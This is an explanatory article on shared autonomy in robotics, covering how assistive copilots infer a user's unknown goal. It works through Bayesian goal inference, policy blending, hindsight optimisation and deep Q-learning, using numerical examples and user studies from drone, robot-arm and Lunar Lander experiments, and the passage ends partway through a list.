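# Shared autonomy: choosing high-value actions close to a user's command when the user's reward function is unknown

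## What shared autonomy is and what the assistant does not know

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated assistant control one machine together to achieve the person's goal. The person gives commands, and the assistant may change each one before the machine carries it out. Shared autonomy is also called "shared control" (*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, 2025). Engineers apply it to robot arms, prosthetic limbs, cars and drones. In *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, an article for general readers, Reddy (2018) traces the basic idea to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949.

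In the research paper behind that article, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked people to land a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, on a small pad with its camera pointing at a particular object in the room (a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door). The person saw only the picture from the drone's camera, which made pointing it easy and finding the pad hard. The assistant's inputs included the drone's position and velocity and the direction to the pad, so it could fly there and land, but they didn't include which object the person had in mind. The person and the assistant together succeeded more often than either did alone.

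Many papers call the user the pilot and the assistant the copilot. Reddy and his coauthors propose that the copilot discard the actions that are likely to turn out badly, then execute the remaining action closest to the pilot's command.

### Why the user stays in the loop

In shared autonomy, as Reddy and colleagues stress, the copilot needs the user's input at every use, however much training it has had. Other methods generally need a person only during training. These include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour, and learning from demonstration, which trains a machine on examples of the task. The copilot still needs the user after training because the information it lacks is new each time. In the drone task, a random draw picked the object for each flight, so even a copilot with perfect flying skills would have to learn from the user's commands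 where to point the camera. Reddy also describes a drone pilot who follows a herd of animals and switches to one that unexpectedly looks injured, a goal the pilot could hardly have written down in advance.

Shared autonomy can provide training data for full autonomy. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people mesh gears with a remote-controlled robot arm, with and without a copilot, and then trained a fully autonomous controller on the successful recordings from each condition. With the same number of human attempts in each condition, the controller trained on assisted recordings inserted the gear in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 for the one trained on unassisted recordings.

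### Values, and a goal the copilot cannot see

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as the drone's position, speed and tilt. An action *a* is what the machine does next, and the command, written *a_h*, is the action the user asks for. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *k* steps away counts γ to the power *k* times its face value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The action value Q is then the total reward to expect, with discounting, from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards:

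Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected value and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

Suppose a drone hovers midway between two landing pads. Flying to a point above either pad takes one step, and descending takes another. Landing on the pad the user wants earns 10, landing on the other earns nothing, and either landing ends the flight. Cutting the motors crashes the drone at once, for −10. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9, the user wants the left pad, and the drone is flown optimally after the first action. If it moves left first, it can land on the next step, so the value of moving left is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hovering first delays the landing by one step, which lowers the value to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Moving right first delays it by two steps, which lowers the value to 7.29. If the user wants the right pad, the values for left and right are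 swapped.

| Action | Value if the user wants the left pad | Value if the user wants the right pad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 9 | 7.29 | 8.145 |
| Hover | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Move right | 7.29 | 9 | 8.145 |
| Cut the motors | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A copilot can rule out the last row without knowing the goal, because crashing is bad for every user. The part of the reward that holds for all goals, such as a penalty for crashing, is called the goal-independent reward. If both pads are equally likely to be the goal, moving left and moving right have the same average value, 8.145, assuming the goal is revealed before the next move. Better sensors would not break this tie, because the goal is in the user's head. A command can break it, as long as people who want the left pad press "left" more often than people who want the right one.

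A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem whose state contains everything relevant to choosing well. The problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) when the decision-maker can't observe some of that information. The same flight can be an MDP for the user, who knows the goal, and a POMDP for the copilot, which doesn't. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) model shared autonomy as a POMDP in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. They add the goal to the robot's state, hold it fixed throughout the task, and treat the user's commands as observations whose probability depends on the goal. The copilot observes the robot's own state perfectly, so it is uncertain only about the goal. As commands come in, it updates the probability of each goal by Bayesian inference and chooses actions based on all of these probabilities.

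Researchers still use this formulation, as Sha and colleagues did for their gear-meshing problem in 2026. It also belongs to a larger family. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Learning from demonstrations and then acting is a special case of this game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) counts the work of Javdani and his coauthors among the early small examples of such games, which have around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in its own test environment.

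### What a copilot may have to work with

Methods differ mostly in what their designers can supply. There are six things a copilot may or may not have:

- The dynamics, meaning what each action does to the state. Reddy and colleagues point out that fitting an accurate model of these can be harder than learning the task itself.
- The set of possible goals. This is reasonable for a few graspable objects on a table, and much less so where users can easily judge a result but could not have specified it.
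- A user model, an assumption about which commands a user gives for each goal. It misleads the copilot when people make systematic mistakes that the model leaves out.
- The reward function, in whole or in part.
- Observed rewards: single scores, such as a button press at the end of a flight, without the function that produced them.
- Demonstrations, which are recordings of people or machines doing the task.

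The phrase "no access to the reward function" can therefore mean several things, and papers that use similar words often address different problems. In the weakest sense, the copilot lacks only the information about which of several known reward functions applies. Javdani and colleagues give their copilot the dynamics, the set of goals, a user model and a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) for every goal, so it lacks only the identity of the user's goal.

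In most of their experiments, Reddy and colleagues supply none of the first three items. They split the reward into a known, goal-independent part and a feedback part they call "unknown, but observed". The copilot has no formula for the feedback part, but it still learns from the task's reward because it receives the score, typically once per trial when the user signals success or failure. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, count this as a limitation because feedback after every episode may tire users and each new task requires new training. Their own copilot trains only on the goal-independent part.

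*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) goes further and trains on recordings of desired behaviour, with no reward. This mostly shifts the difficulty to producing the recordings, since good ones already contain much of the information a reward function would supply. Sha and colleagues object to methods of this kind because, once a competent autonomous controller exists, remote control is often no longer the bottleneck. Their own copilot doesn't need such a controller, but they do train it on a signal for success in the particular task.

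A copilot can also aim at something that should help with most goals, without ever trying to estimate the user's reward or goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) rewards the copilot for increasing the user's ability to affect what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a theorem connecting that aim to the user's own reward, but the theorem still assumes something about what users want, namely that the user's possible reward functions are uniformly distributed.

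*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) divides the field differently, into methods that infer the goal explicitly and methods that only correct individual actions. The correcting methods improve how the machine carries out each action, but they do not represent the whole task and cannot plan across its stages.

### Lunar Lander and its simulated pilots

Much of the evidence comes from Lunar Lander, a small video game in which the player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and two side thrusters. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page documents the standard version, which has four actions: do nothing, or fire one of the three engines. The landing pad in this version is always at the same coordinates, so a program can learn to land there without human help.

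Reddy and colleagues changed this to make the user necessary. Their version has six discrete actions, which combine three steering settings (left, right, off) with two for the main engine (on, off). The state is eight numbers that give position, velocity, angle, angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. At the start of each episode, the game places the landing site at random along the surface. Two flags mark the site for the human player, but the copilot's eight numbers do not include it. The goal-independent part of the reward penalises speed and tilt, and the feedback part gives a large bonus for landing at the site and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, at 50 steps a second.

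A trained copilot that could not see the landing site and had no pilot to guide it landed correctly in 2.6% of episodes. It crashed in only 16%, which suggests that it had more trouble knowing where to land than staying in control. A program that could see the site, trained to play as well as possible, succeeded 72% of the time. Later papers changed the game again, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Schaff and Walter let the pilot set the engines to any thrust instead of switching them on and off, and *FlashBack* (2025) uses a version with one engine on each side, where turning left takes extra thrust on the right.

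Training a copilot can take hundreds of episodes or far more, so researchers usually begin with simulated pilots. Two standard ones are good players with an added handicap. The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with a fixed probability, to imitate slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues set that probability at 0.85, so the pilot makes a new decision about every seven steps, or 0.13 seconds. The noisy pilot sometimes takes a random action, to imitate hitting the wrong key. It does so 30% of the time in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, 25% in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021), and 50% in Schaff and Walter's experiments, so the noisy pilot's skill varies between papers. Flying alone in Reddy and colleagues' six-action game, both pilots landed correctly in 15% of episodes, while the laggy pilot crashed in 75% and the noisy pilot in 70%.

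The sensor pilot fires the side thruster that pushes the craft toward the landing site. It takes no account of gravity and never uses the main engine. Tan and colleagues give the exact rule for a site at position 0. If the craft is left of −0.1, the pilot fires the left engine, which pushes the craft right. If the craft is right of 0.1, it does the reverse, and in between it does nothing. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, this pilot crashed every time it flew alone. Its commands are useless for flying the craft, but they indicate to the copilot which way the site lies.

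None of these three learned from people. Schaff and Walter built imitation pilots by recording nine novices playing Lunar Lander and training a separate neural network to copy each one, including their mistakes. Flying alone, these pilots landed correctly in 0.3% of episodes and crashed in 99.6%. The laggy and noisy pilots succeeded 39% and 20% of the time in the same version of the game, which is some reason to doubt that a good player with a handicap simulates a beginner well.

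A network trained to copy people from a few minutes of play tends to fail once the copilot steers the machine into situations that the recordings do not cover. Sha and colleagues avoid this by finding the moments most similar to the current one in less than five minutes of recorded control, then replaying short runs of the commands that followed, with some random variation. Their pilot, like the imitation pilots, still relies on the assumption that people steer the same way with a copilot as without one. Both papers list this as a limitation, because real users adapt to the help they get.

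## Inferring the goal explicitly from the user's commands

A copilot that has a list of possible goals and a user model can calculate how probable each goal is, and revise the figures with every command. If P(g) is the probability of goal *g* before a command arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(g | s, a_h) = P(a_h | s, g) P(g) / Σ P(a_h | s, g′) P(g′)

The numerator is the probability of the command if *g* were the goal, multiplied by the probability of *g* before the command. The denominator adds up this product for every goal *g′* on the list, so the new probabilities sum to 1. They are then the starting probabilities for the next command.

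The user model supplies P(a_h | s, g). The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which the user makes mistakes but better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a_h | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a_h))

Here Q_g is the action value if *g* is the goal, ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the user favours better actions. If β is 0, every command is equally likely whatever the goal, so the copilot learns nothing about the goal from the user's commands. As β grows, the modelled user approaches one who never makes a mistake.

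Suppose a user can only press "left" or "right" and has one of two goals, left or right, which are equally likely at first. Let β be 1, and let the correct button be worth 1 more than the wrong one. A user who wants the left goal then presses "left" with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and a user who wants the right goal presses it with probability 0.27. One "left" therefore raises the probability of the left goal from 0.5 to 0.73. As long as the value gap stays at 1, each further "left" multiplies the odds of the left goal by e, so its probability is 0.88 after two presses and 0.95 after three. A "right" after that lowers it back to 0.88.

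In the earlier drone example, moving toward the correct pad was worth 1.71 more than moving toward the wrong one. That wider gap makes a single "left" command stronger evidence, enough to give a probability of 0.85 that the user wants the left pad. A "hover" command provides no evidence because hovering was worth the same for either pad.

Javdani and colleagues derive their version of this user model by assuming that the probability of a whole sequence of commands falls exponentially with its total cost. As a result, their Q_g accounts for the user's future mistakes. They also let one goal have several acceptable targets. In one example, a robot hand can grasp a ball in 16 ways, and a command that suits any of these grasps counts as evidence that the user wants the ball.

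The method infers the goal only from the user's commands, not from the machine's movement. If movement also counted as evidence, a copilot that rated the left pad as more likely could steer the drone there and then treat the drone's progress as further evidence for the left pad.

For a robot arm with many joints, summing over all the ways a user might continue is slow. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) derive a shortcut. For each goal, the copilot adds the cost of the user's path so far to the cost of the best path from there to the goal, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start to the goal. The larger this difference, or detour, the less likely the goal. Suppose cost is path length and the user has moved 6 units. The first object is now 6 units away and was 8 units from the start, so its detour is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. The second is now 9 units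 away and was 14 from the start, so its detour is 6 + 9 − 14 = 1. The second object is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely as the first, even though the first is closer.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested a version of this rule that used squared speed in place of length, on recordings of people steering a robot arm toward the farther of two objects. It picked the right object for a much larger share of each movement than a rule that always picked the nearest object. The comparison was biased against the nearest-object rule because the target was never the nearer object. They estimated that a fair mix of targets would have raised that rule's success rate by almost 0.5, but it would still have been lower than the other rule's.

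The detour rule failed in other arrangements. When two objects lay in line with the starting point, any small wobble counted more heavily against the nearer one, so the rule favoured the farther one.

### Predicting the goal, then blending

Once the copilot has a probable goal, it has to decide how far to act on it. In the approach called predict-then-blend, it picks the most likely goal, works out its own action *a_c* for that goal, and executes a weighted average of this action and the command:

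a = (1 − w) a_h + w a_c

The blending weight *w* is the copilot's share of the blended command. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that *w* rise with the copilot's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where *d* is the distance to the predicted goal and *D* is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With a cut-off of 40 cm, confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 cm from the object.

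Many older designs are special cases of this blending. A robot that takes over for the last few centimetres of a grasp switches *w* from 0 to 1, and a force field that pushes the machine away from obstacles is a blend with a constant *w*.

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students steer a robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In the "timid" mode, the copilot's share of control, *w*, rose with its confidence but levelled off before it had full control. In the "aggressive" mode, the copilot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers also controlled whether the copilot started with the right goal. In half of the tasks they told it the goal, and in the other half it went for the nearest object until the user's input came closer to the intended object.

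Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the copilot was wrong than when it was right, and 19.4 seconds longer in the aggressive mode than in the timid one. The 19.4-second difference was measured with a copilot that was deliberately wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive mode was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the copilot were wrong less than 16% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from eight people and one kind of staged error.

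Users mostly preferred the mode they were faster with (correlation 0.66). The exceptions were some people who chose the timid mode on easy tasks with a correct copilot because they felt more in control, even though they were slightly slower with it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the amount of help should depend on the copilot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the individual user.

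Averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one, and better prediction does not remove this weakness. Suppose a drone is flying toward a tree. The user commands a swerve to the left at 1 metre per second, and the copilot plans to swerve right at the same speed. Either swerve would clear the tree, but with *w* at 0.5 the sideways movements cancel and the drone hits it. This could happen even if the copilot had the right goal, since both routes might lead to the same pad. Averaging also makes little sense for engines that can only be on or off, as in Reddy and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander.

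If the copilot's action is the exact opposite of the command, a weight of 0.5 stops the machine. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always get it moving again with some other command, except in the contrived case where the copilot blocks every command in turn, but doing so may take effort. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) blended commands equally with the output of a pretrained robot controller. Users in simulation succeeded 44% of the time, the same as with no help, and one of the tasks required sustained movement against the controller.

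### Choosing the best action for all the goals at once

Predict-then-blend gives little help until one goal stands out, which can take a long time on a cluttered table. Javdani and colleagues drop the step of picking a goal. Their copilot scores each action under every goal and weights the scores by the goals' current probabilities:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(s, a)

where *b*, the belief, is the set of goal probabilities after the latest command. It then favours the action with the best total. The "average" column in the earlier drone table is this calculation with both pads at 0.5. After one "left", with the probabilities at 0.85 and 0.15, moving left scores 8.74, hovering 8.1 and moving right 7.55, so the copilot moves left.

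The benefit comes when some action suits several goals. Suppose the drone starts well short of both pads, and flying forward is worth 7 whichever pad the user wants. Heading directly for one pad is worth 7.2 if it is the right one and 6 if it isn't. If the pads are equally likely, flying forward has an expected value of 7 and either direct route has an expected value of 6.6, so the copilot flies forward without knowing which pad the user wants. A predict-then-blend copilot that measures confidence by the gap between the two probabilities would have zero confidence here and do nothing.

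The method is called hindsight optimisation because each Q_g is calculated as if the goal were already known. The copilot therefore chooses its next action as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards. Javdani and colleagues make this assumption because finding the optimal action in a POMDP is generally intractable, whereas the problem for each known goal can be solved in real time.

The drawback of hindsight optimisation is that the copilot never acts to gain information. In the drone table, moving left or right averaged 8.145 and hovering 8.1, so hindsight optimisation would send the drone toward one of the pads at random. Now suppose the user can only signal the goal while the drone hovers. Hovering first is still worth 8.1, because the copilot then learns the goal and flies straight to it. Moving first is worth at most 7.33, because the copilot has to stop later to learn the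 goal, and half the time it has gone the wrong way. Hindsight optimisation would still move first, because it assumes the copilot will learn the goal whichever action it takes.

Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in shared autonomy. Users give commands all the time, so the copilot gets information without seeking it, and people would probably find it frustrating to have a machine probe them for answers. Dragan and Srinivasa are more open to the idea, and suggest that a copilot could improve its predictions by deliberately acting in ways that help it distinguish between its hypotheses.

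To keep the machine responsive, Javdani and colleagues also penalize the copilot by the squared difference between its action and the user's command. The copilot therefore balances progress toward the likely goals against staying close to the command.

They compared this copilot with predict-then-blend in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics, who used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Both copilots used the same goal prediction, and the blending one used the distance-based measure of confidence. With hindsight optimisation, people finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). They did not like it more, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the faster system. On a seven-point scale of how much they would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.9 and hindsight optimisation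 4.1. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so with only ten people the study does not settle which copilot users prefer.

The participants knew they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but they felt less in control. One disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own, and another came to slightly prefer the method after learning how the robot behaved. People who preferred hindsight optimisation tended to let the robot do most of the work and pushed the joystick only to correct its choice of object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help.

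Javdani and colleagues recalculated what the copilot would have done for one of the people who preferred blending if it had known the goal from the start. In places, the person's commands would still have opposed the copilot's actions. Goal inference cannot fix that kind of conflict, because the cost function for each goal was a simple formula based on distance, and this person evidently wanted to reach the object in a different way.

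### Copilots that make their own list of goals

In both studies, the researchers gave the copilot a complete list of objects. A kitchen offers far more possible goals, and they change as the user works. Once the oven is open, for example, putting food in it becomes a likely next goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* handles this with a particle filter, a standard method that tracks something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses and replacing them over time. Each guess, or particle, is a goal such as "open the oven". Earlier methods are the special case in which the copilot never changes its initial list of goals.

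A large language model guesses the goals from a written description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected. Many copies of this request run in parallel. The copilot groups proposals that mean the same thing and stops requesting more once at most 5% of them have appeared only once, for instance 2 out of 40. It discards the proposals that appeared only once and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the proposals.

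Commands then update the weights by Bayes' rule, with a user model that replaces the action value with direction:

P(a_h | s, g) ∝ exp(β [cos(a_h, a_c) + 1])

The cosine is 1 when the command points the same way as the copilot's own action for that goal, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. With β at 1, a command that points along the route for one goal and at right angles to the route for another raises the first goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, as a value gap of 1 did in the two-button example. Using the cosine means the designers don't have to define a reward function for every goal, but the copilot still needs a way to carry out each one. The language model writes short programs that generate the copilot's actions, and later revises them using recordings of the user's corrections. If there is no program for a goal, the copilot defaults to a straight line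 to the object.

The copilot limits how much it acts on its predictions. No goal's weight can exceed 0.95, so a few commands are always enough to change the predicted goal. The copilot blends only when the top goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and even then it sets *w* to just 0.1. If the commands point away from the copilot's action for every goal on the list, it gives the user full control.

Twelve people tried this copilot and three alternatives on household tasks with a robot arm. The first alternative was plain remote control. The second was SAPS, the blending system that Zhou and colleagues tested, in which the user told the controller the goal aloud. The third was CASPER, a 2025 system in which a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) infers an action and an object from how the user steers. Once the user confirms the guess, the robot performs the whole action on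 its own, using a library of skills.

On tasks for which the copilots had ready-made skills or training, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than SAPS and CASPER. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users lost time overriding it. On other tasks, the particle filter started with no skills, so users had to steer through each whole task on the first attempt. By the third attempt they succeeded every time, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Because users repeated those tasks with the particle filter, practice may explain part of the improvement.

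Eleven of the twelve participants ranked the particle filter first, even though it was only about as successful and fast as plain remote control, which the twelfth chose. It did reduce the time people spent steering. The study did little to test perception, because the researchers put printed markers on the objects so that the robot could identify them reliably.

Another way to avoid a fixed list is to build the list from what the camera sees. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that finds regions that stand out in the image, separates them into objects, and keeps the parts that the gripper could grasp. As the user moves the arm, the system raises the probability of regions that fit the arm's path and lowers that of the others. The paper calls this "goal-free", meaning that nobody specifies the goals in advance. The system still uses a list of candidates, which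 stays fixed until it next looks at the scene.

The test covered 20 steps in three scenarios: making tea, fetching medicine, and packing belongings into a bag. The correct target was among the candidates in all 20. On average, the system identified it as the most probable 3.7 seconds after starting to update the probabilities and 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. The correct target then remained the most probable for 96.4% of the remaining time.

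The head start was long in large part because the operator worked slowly. Seeing the robot only through video and steering with a joystick, the operator took between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt each grasp. Analysing the scene took another 4.9 seconds on average, while each probability update took about a seventh of a millisecond, so the Bayesian part adds almost no delay.

Small, similar objects were the hardest to predict. In one trial with three tea bags, the system ranked the correct one first from the start, before the arm's movement could have given any information, but kept it first for only 67.4% of the remaining time. All the data came from one operator, and Kenny and colleagues ran the system on recordings with no assistance active. The test therefore shows that early prediction is possible on a real robot, but not whether it helps users.

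The direction of a movement often doesn't show what the user means to do next. A person reaching for an apple may want to put it on a plate, drop it in a basket or hand it to someone. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe both the current action ("pick up the apple") and the goal it serves ("put the apple on the plate"). The model receives images of four moments from the robot's cameras and a list of the actions already completed, but not the joystick commands. The training data came from 6,600 recordings of robots, to which the researchers added descriptions of 13,653 actions and 9,702 goals.

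They scored the descriptions by how similar in meaning they were to the correct ones, with identical descriptions scoring 1. The model scored 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for goals, while the best of six other models scored 0.581 and 0.564. When neither the action nor the goal had appeared in training, the model's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717, still well ahead of the other models.

Surprisingly little of this performance came from the movement data. A version given only the scene at the start of each action and the list of completed actions scored 0.793 and 0.792. Apparently, those two inputs are enough most of the time for the model to predict what a person is likely to want. That helps with common goals but gives less reason to trust the model with an unusual one.

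Jia and colleagues then gave the predicted goal as a written instruction to a robot controller, which took over once the user approved the goal. Over five tasks, with five trials each, users spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the predictions and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each prediction took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, compared with about 2 to 3.5 seconds for the other two models. The controller was trained on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so only the goal inference was open-ended. It also moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering did not always mean finishing sooner. The user has to approve each goal because the model that predicts it gives no reliable measure of its own confidence. A copilot that blends continuously would need such a measure to set *w*.

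### Where explicit inference breaks down

Bayes' rule compares the goals on the list only with one another. If a command would have a probability of 3% under one goal and 1% under another, the first goal becomes three times as likely relative to the second, even though neither explains the command well. Suppose the drone's user wants to land on a third pad, farther to the left, that isn't on the copilot's list. After three "left" commands in the two-button example, the copilot would assign a 95% probability to the wrong pad and try to land there.

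Some copilots check for a missing goal. Kenny and colleagues describe an earlier one that hands back control when the user's actions fit none of its known goals, and the particle filter does the same when the commands point away from every candidate. The particle filter's check would come too late for the drone's user, because a command toward the third pad also points toward the listed one until the drone has passed it. Generating the list automatically makes a missing goal less likely overall, but the particle filter discards proposals that come up only once, and those are the unusual goals for which a user might most need to steer.

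Calculating Q_g also requires knowing what each action does. This was manageable in Javdani and colleagues' study, where the joysticks set the velocity of a robot hand and the cost depended only on the hand's distance from the object. It is harder in Lunar Lander, where the value of firing an engine depends on how the spacecraft will be moving and tilting many steps later. One variant of Reddy and colleagues' copilot instead learns Q_g by trial and error, but it still needs the list of goals and the user model.

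The user model may be the hardest part to get right. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, some people moved the robot arm one joint at a time. This is a sensible way to simplify the problem, but under a model based on path length it counts as a series of detours. People also change how they steer when they get help. In the same study, goals were harder to predict in the aggressive mode because users moved less precisely. Javdani and colleagues assume that users steer as if they had no help, yet the participants who liked their copilot best did the opposite. When someone lets the robot do most of the steering, pushing the joystick means "not that one" and letting go means "carry on", but the model can't represent either meaning.

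Timing can also distort the copilot's inference. The update treats every command as a new decision, but most of the laggy pilot's commands only repeat the previous one. In the two-button example with β at 1, a typical run of seven "left" commands from this pilot would raise the probability of the left goal to 0.999, although the single decision behind them justifies only 0.73. If that decision was a slip, the copilot would assign almost all the probability to the wrong goal. Setting β too high has much the same effect.

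## Learning action values from commands and feedback without a model of the goal

To do without a list of goals, known dynamics and a user model, Reddy and colleagues treat the user as part of the copilot's environment. The command becomes one more sensor reading, which they append to the rest of the observation:

s̃ = (s, a_h)

In Lunar Lander, s̃ combines the eight numbers that describe the craft with the pilot's current choice among the six actions. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, learns the action value Q(s, a_h, a), which depends on the command as well as the situation and the action.

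No part of this network explicitly represents a goal, but it can still learn to account for the user's intent. In the example of the drone hovering between two landing pads, suppose that users want each pad equally often and press the correct button 85% of the time. Among training flights in which the copilot moves left after a "left" command, the user wanted the left pad in 85%, which makes moving left worth 9, and the right pad in the other 15%, which makes it worth 7.29. The average is 8.74. For moving right after a "left" command, the average is 7.55. Hindsight optimisation produced the same two numbers by Bayesian inference, but it needed a list of the pads and a user model, whereas the network only needs to average the outcomes of training flights.

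The network learns to decode a command only as far as this helps it predict reward. If two goals call for the same actions, it doesn't need to distinguish them. A command can also be useful even if it isn't a sensible action. If users confuse the two buttons and press "right" 85% of the time when they want the left pad, the network will learn that moving left is worth 8.74 after a "right" command, whereas a Bayesian copilot with the standard user model would head for the wrong pad.

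Learned values can also include the benefit of waiting for information, which hindsight optimisation ignores. In the earlier example where the user could signal the goal only while the drone hovered, flights that began with a hover would land sooner on average. The network could learn from this that hovering first is better.

### The known and unknown parts of the reward

Reddy and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

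R(s, a, s′) = R_general(s, a, s′) + R_feedback(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the state after the action. The designers write R_general, and the program can calculate it at every step. In the drone task, R_general penalises distance from the landing pad, because every user has to reach the pad wherever they want the camera to point. R_feedback depends on the user's goal. The copilot never has the function that determines R_feedback, so it can't calculate a landing's score in advance and receives the score only after the landing.

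The copilot needs those scores only for training. Afterwards, it can assist without further feedback because the network's weights hold what it has learned about how commands relate to outcomes.

R_general makes learning much faster than it would be with one signal per flight. A copilot can learn from it to fly level and slowly before it has ever landed in the right place. However, this only works if R_general is informative, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to design a rich reward that suits all users.

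The experiments did not test how well users themselves supply the unknown part of the reward. In Lunar Lander, the feedback reward depended on whether the craft landed at the marked site. In the drone task, motion tracking detected the landing, and an experimenter pressed a button to record whether the camera pointed at the assigned object. Users who give their own feedback may forget to press the button, change their minds during a flight, or reward a landing that was only close to the site.

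### How the copilot trains

The copilot is trained with a form of Q-learning, which improves its estimate of an action's value using its own estimates for the next step. After every step, the copilot stores the observation (including the command), the action the machine executed, the reward, and the next observation. It then trains on random samples from this store, a technique called experience replay, so it can learn repeatedly from the same few seconds of a person's time.

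For each sample, the program calculates a target:

y = r + γ Q̂(s̃′, a*)

where s̃′ is the next observation, *a** is the action that the network currently rates highest there, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network that the program updates only at intervals. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between *y* and the current estimate Q(s̃, a). At the end of an episode there is no next step, so the target is just the final reward. If a correct landing earns 10 and γ is 0.9, the network first learns that the final action is worth 10, then that the one before it is worth 9, and so on back through the flight. In this way a single signal at the end comes to affect the values of much earlier actions.

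Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one copy of the network and scores it with another, which reduces overestimation. Suppose three actions are each worth 5, but the network estimates them at 4, 5 and 6. Taking the highest estimate gives 6. Another copy of the network, with somewhat different errors, is less likely to overrate the same action.

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn about the best action from episodes in which the machine did something else. Reddy and colleagues needed this because their copilot stays close to the user's command, so it often doesn't take the action it rates highest. In their article for general readers, they note that popular on-policy methods, which learn from the actions of the current policy, give no guarantee about how often the copilot ignores the user. People steer by watching what their commands do, so if the copilot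 overrides them too often, their commands get worse and the copilot loses its only source of information about the goal.

Staying close to the user's commands also helps early in training, when the network's value estimates are still poor. If the copilot leaves enough of the commands unchanged, it and the user start out performing about as well as the user alone, whereas a program learning the whole task from scratch would start by acting at random.

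A standard deep Q-network updates its weights after every step, which can make the controls lag while a person is flying. Reddy and colleagues therefore used neural fitted Q-iteration, a variant that updates only between episodes.

They also reduced the human time required by first training the copilot without a user, then fine-tuning it on data from the person it would assist. For the drone, the first stage used a crude simulation that treated the craft as a single point, with perfect sensors, no outside forces and exact execution of every velocity command. The simulation chose a random camera direction for each flight and hid it from the copilot, as in the real task.

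A copilot that trains without a user can learn to fly, but it can't learn what commands mean. In Lunar Lander, the stand-in for an absent pilot always gives the "do nothing" command, so that part of the observation never changes. The copilot has to learn what commands mean during fine-tuning, for which there was little human data. Each participant played 30 assisted episodes of Lunar Lander, lasting at most 20 seconds each, or flew 20 assisted episodes with the drone. By comparison, training with simulated pilots took 236 episodes for the laggy pilot, 604 for the noisy pilot and 800 for the sensor pilot.

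### When the list of goals is available

The same network can use an inferred goal in place of the raw command. Reddy and colleagues compared three versions of the copilot with the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander, where the goal is the position of the landing site:

- The Bayesian version first learns by Q-learning how valuable each action is for each possible site. It uses those values in a noisily rational user model, finds the most probable site given the commands so far, and appends that site to the observation.
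- The supervised version has no user model. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, learns to predict the site from recordings of the pilot's commands.
- The raw-command version appends only the current command.

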